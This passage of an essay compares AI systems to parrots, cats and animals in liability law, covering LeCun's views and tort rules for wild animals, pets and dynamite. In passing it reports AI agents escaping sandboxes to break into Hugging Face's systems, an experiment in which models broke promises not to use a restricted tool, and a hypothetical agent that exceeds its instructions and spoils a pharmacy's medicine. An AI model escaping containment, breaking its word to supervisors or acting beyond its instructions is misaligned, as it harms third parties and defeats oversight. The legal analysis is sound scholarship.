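Bender and Koller made one easily tested prediction, that correctly completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. They had given GPT-2 those words five times, and it never answered eight. OpenAI showed the prediction was wrong in May 2020, before their paper appeared, when it reported that GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right in one test and about 80% of three-digit additions. OpenAI searched the training data for a sample of the three-digit problems and found fewer than 1% of them, so the model can't have simply copied most of the answers.

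By late 2026, AI systems had also proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. Nobody had written those proofs before, so the systems could not have been repeating them. They may have combined known techniques in a new way, but mathematicians do that too, so saying that a model "only recombines" no longer identifies much of a limitation.

LeCun himself explains why training can take a model beyond its source text. He told Manyika that developers can check programs and mathematical proofs automatically, so training can reward a correct proof even if no person has written anything like it. He also says that systems that generate many candidates and select the best are no longer "pure" language models. His claim may still hold for pure models, but people use the whole system.

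The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes it harder to infer from these images that AI is safe. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that LeCun blamed OpenAI's "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents. He said the agents had done exactly what they were asked to do and that such incidents are "totally preventable".

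He may be right about the cause, but his explanation implies that these agents need good containment, whereas comparing them to parrots suggests they don't. He also thinks many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If so, more incidents are likely, even though better engineers could prevent them. An agent can break into a server by typing commands, without a cat's understanding of the physical world.

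More recent research gives the cat comparison some support. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes a study, posted by LeCun and Randall Balestriero on October 29, in which a small, well-trained model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. The result is a reason to take LeCun's research program seriously, but it is weak evidence of how much damage a language model could do on a computer network.

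The parrot paper's warning about fluency has held up much better than its account of what models can do. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, for instance, the wording of the model's promise not to use a restricted tool gave the supervisor almost no indication of whether the model would keep it. A mathematician can check an AI's proof by reading each step, but a supervisor has to check what the agent did, however well written its promise is.

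## Wild animals and pets in the law of liability for AI

Most animal images of AI only hint at a policy, but in accident law the choice of animal can decide who pays. The judge-made common law of England, the United States and other countries has long treated a tiger's keeper differently from a dog's, and some legal scholars want courts to treat AI systems like one animal or the other.

### The tiger and the ram

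Under strict liability, the keeper of a wild animal has to pay for the harm it does even if nobody can show that the keeper was careless. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, defines a wild animal as one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained (reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*). Under California's standard jury instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 461* (2003), keepers are responsible "no matter how carefully they guard or restrain their animals".

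According to Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003), the rule applies only when the injury results from a dangerous tendency typical of such an animal, so someone who trips over a sleeping tiger would presumably have to prove that its keeper was careless.

The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only for a dangerous tendency that is abnormal for that kind of animal, and only if the keeper knew or had reason to know about it. Otherwise the victim has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

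England's Animals Act 1971 draws a similar line and defines a dangerous species by what its "fully grown animals" are normally like. The keeper of a tiger cub is therefore liable from the first day, even if the cub is docile. A court applying the same test to a new AI system would have to guess what the fully developed system will be like, because nobody has seen it. The Act's rule for other animals is harder to apply, and Deka Chambers (2021) quotes English judges who called it "oracular and opaque" and "grotesque".

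The pet rule can be hard on victims. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh*, Chief Judge Siddoway (2015) describes how Jay Rhodes, an 82-year-old farmer in Washington state, let a friend keep a ram on his land. The friend had picked it as the friendliest of three bottle-fed lambs, and it caused no trouble for a month. Then it knocked Rhodes down and kept butting him for up to half an hour, until a neighbor distracted it. Rhodes spent 16 days in the hospital.

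Rhodes refused to accuse his friend of negligence and argued instead that everyone knows rams are dangerous. He lost, because a bad temper is normal for a ram. The court also relied on an older argument that a stud animal's dangerous temper is inseparable from its usefulness for breeding. AI developers could make a similar argument, since an agent's ability to find its own way around obstacles makes it both more useful and more dangerous.

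### Dogs, wolves and dynamite

Legal scholars compared machines to animals well before chatbots. In *Sit, Stay, Drive*, Duffy and Hopkins (2013) proposed treating self-driving cars like dogs, since both are property that can act independently, and making the car's owner strictly liable. Strict liability is not the traditional rule for pets, but some legislatures have adopted it for dogs. In Washington, for instance, the owner of a dog that bites someone in a public place is liable without proof of fault, but the owner of a ram is not.

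In *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, Scherer (2016) used the liability rules for both wild animals and pets. If Farmer Jones's pet wolf kills a neighbor's chickens, Jones has to pay even if the wolf had always been tame. If the animal is a Chihuahua, the neighbor has to show that it had been violent before. Scherer suggested that courts might treat autonomous weapons like the wolf, and AI systems that seem harmless or have a proven safety record like the Chihuahua. He also considered comparing AI to a corporation, an employee, a child and a prisoner.

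*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) supports the employee comparison, drawing on the doctrine that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. Under that doctrine, the claimant usually has to show that the employee did something wrong, and it is unclear what carelessness would mean for software. The animal rules avoid this difficulty because courts don't have to decide whether a wild animal behaved reasonably.

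In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil applied the wild-animal rule to the most advanced AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing such systems to keeping a pet tiger or blasting with dynamite. He thinks negligence law is too narrow. If a driver runs someone over in an SUV, a court will ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a developer ran the usual safety tests, but not whether it was reasonable to release a system that nobody fully understands.

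If a model still has a 1% chance of causing $50 million in damage after its developer has taken all the usual precautions, the expected damage is $500,000. The developer can ignore this sum under negligence law, but under strict liability it would save money on average by paying for a further safeguard that removed the risk for less than $500,000.

Weil argues that strict liability would slow development only where the expected harm is about as large as the benefits. That is too optimistic, because a developer that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit will hold back some systems that are worth having. The law on rams reflects this concern, since the whole community gains from livestock breeding.

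The dynamite comparison rests on a separate rule for abnormally dangerous activities. Henson (2024) argues in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that this rule should apply to AI because AI's creators admit that they don't know what it can do. Under the Restatement, the activity must carry a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone is careful, and it must not be "one of common usage". Using a chatbot would fail the second condition, but training the most powerful models might meet it because few companies do that.

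Two arguments for strict liability do not depend on AI resembling a predator. Cvetković (2025), in *Black Box as a Justification for Strict Liability for AI-Related Damage*, bases strict liability on the difficulty of seeing how a system reached its decision. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues on moral grounds that people owe each other care, and that handing a task to something that cannot care, such as dynamite or AI, can wrong a neighbor even if the choice was reasonable.

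### Darling's case for animals

Kate Darling, a robot ethics researcher at MIT, uses animal comparisons to make machines seem less frightening. In *The New Breed* (2021), she argues that comparing robots to people leads us to expect that robots will replace us and raises "strange questions" about responsibility for harm. She writes that animals, like robots, sense, decide, act and learn, and that people have used them for thousands of years to do what people can't do alone. Her book is mainly about physical robots, but she thinks much of it applies to AI in general.

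Darling's warning draws on the late Middle Ages, when European courts tried animals for crimes and even appointed lawyers for them. According to InsideHook, she sees signs of the same thinking in proposals to hold robots accountable. She argues that people have found many ways of dealing with harm by animals without treating the animal as a moral agent, though she doesn't want the law to treat robots exactly like animals.

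*The New Breed* (Grommé, Odendaal and ten Berge, 2023), a review essay on the book, lists some of the options she takes from this history: licenses for owners or operators, compulsory training, disclosure of risks, and commissions on robotics. Most of these duties fall on owners or producers.

Her argument against blaming the machine is convincing, since a fine can't punish a program that has no money. But the argument doesn't depend on the comparison with animals, because the law doesn't hold toasters responsible either. The comparison adds the idea that a thing can act unpredictably and still be somebody's responsibility.

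### An agent switches off the refrigerators

Suppose a property company uses an AI agent to cut a building's electricity bill. One night the agent classifies a circuit as wasting power and turns it off. The circuit runs the refrigerators of a pharmacy on the ground floor, and medicine worth $200,000 spoils. The property company had followed the instructions, and the developer had run the usual tests and had not foreseen this kind of failure.

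| Rule | What the pharmacy has to prove | Who bears the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wild animal | The defendant owned, kept or controlled the agent, and the agent caused the damage | The property company, perhaps with the developer |
| Pet | The same, and that the defendant knew or had reason to know of an abnormal dangerous tendency | The pharmacy |
| Product liability | The agent was defective, and the defect caused the damage | The developer if there was a defect, otherwise the pharmacy |
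| Negligence | The defendant failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the damage | Probably the pharmacy |

Under the wild-animal rule, the developer might also count as a keeper if the agent runs on the developer's servers. The pharmacy would also have to show that the damage came from a danger typical of such agents, such as taking steps nobody approved.

Under the pet rule, the result would change if another customer had reported a similar shutdown a month earlier. One dog's bite reveals little about other dogs, but copies of a model share the same parameters, so the report would have given the developer reason to know that other copies might do the same. The developer could still use the defense that worked for the ram's owner. If every agent on the market sometimes exceeds its instructions, the tendency is normal for agents, and the traditional rule would not make anyone strictly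 liable for it, even if it were well known.

In a product liability claim, the pharmacy's experts might argue that the agent should have asked for approval before turning off a circuit. An American court would usually also ask whether the risk was foreseeable. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, points out that negligence, product liability and strict liability claims all require some foreseeability, while AI companies often say they can't know how a system reached a harmful decision.

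Even under the wild-animal rule, a developer's liability depends on what it could have foreseen. Weil limits a tiger owner's liability to foreseeable harms that arise from the danger of keeping a tiger. The owner is liable for a mauling even without foreseeing that the tiger would escape through a skylight, because tigers are known to maul people. The pharmacy would similarly argue that agents are known to exceed their instructions, even if nobody had thought of refrigerators. A more general description of the danger makes the developer liable more often.

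The pharmacy's case is also stronger because its loss was physical. The Restatement's strict liability rules for animals cover physical harm, so they might not help a company whose agent made a ruinous trade. They might not have helped Hugging Face either, if OpenAI's agents broke into its systems without physically damaging anything.

### Makers, copies and missing keepers

A tiger's keeper can improve the cage but not redesign the animal, whereas an AI developer can retrain the model. A rule that holds only the AI's keeper liable may therefore fall on someone who could have done little to prevent the harm. The owner of a self-driving car, for example, has much less influence on how it drives than a dog owner has on how the dog behaves. Pearson (2026) goes further and proposes shielding end users of AI from negligence claims because the models are so complex and unpredictable.

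Weil avoids the problem by making the developer liable. But the comparison with a tiger then gives his proposal little support, since the law of wild animals holds the keeper liable, not the breeder. Darling thinks the existence of a maker could even make blame easier to assign, according to a journalist's review of *The New Breed*. That is plausible when one company makes and runs the system, but less so when one trains a model, another adapts it and a third gives it access to a building.

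Keeper liability is also hard to apply to AI models because they can be copied. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, it keeps its own copy while thousands of strangers acquire theirs. If each of them counts as the keeper of only one copy, the developer is not liable as keeper for harm caused by the others, even though its training produced the dangerous tendency. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, adds that property law relies on tracing things to their owners, which becomes harder if AI systems can replicate themselves and do business independently.

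The keepers of real animals can also be hard to find. *Python Hunting* (Stone and Stone, 2025) compares abandoned robots to the Burmese pythons that pet owners and breeders probably released into the Florida Everglades. The snakes have multiplied, and according to one study the paper cites, raccoon and opossum numbers have fallen by 99%. There may be nobody to sue, or the damage may exceed what the culprit can pay. Under the English Act, the last keeper of an abandoned animal remains liable until somebody else takes it over, but that helps victims only if they can find the last keeper.

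Stone and Stone therefore propose measures that apply before harm occurs, such as licenses for developers and owners, a tag on each machine, kill switches and criminal penalties for abandonment. They also suggest bounties for hunting stray machines, although they concede that Florida's similar effort against pythons seems to be failing.

The animal rules also assume that the keeper can afford to pay. A tiger can kill only a few people, whereas Weil worries about disasters that would bankrupt any company or leave no courts to sue in. He wants judges to add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a catastrophe was possible. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and 1,000 such accidents occur for each catastrophe, the punitive damages would be $1 billion per accident. With only 10 such accidents, they would be $100 billion each, which hardly any company or insurer could pay. Weil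 accepts that in such a case the government may have to approve systems before their release.

### What courts and legislatures have done

No court or legislature appears to have adopted the animal comparison for AI. In 2024 Weil considered negligence the only route to liability clearly available under American law. The European Union has moved closer to the product model, with a 2024 directive that counts software as a product. A committee of the European Parliament had earlier proposed a legal status that would make robots themselves liable, but it never became law. That proposal was nearer to the medieval animal trials.

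Scherer expected American courts to settle such cases by analogy, because he thought Congress was unlikely to act. Courts have done this with new technology before. The Institute for Law & AI notes that in the mid-2000s, US judges in censorship cases compared search engines to newspaper editors. But the Washington judges would not extend strict liability even to rams, and said the legislature could do so, as it already had for dog bites.
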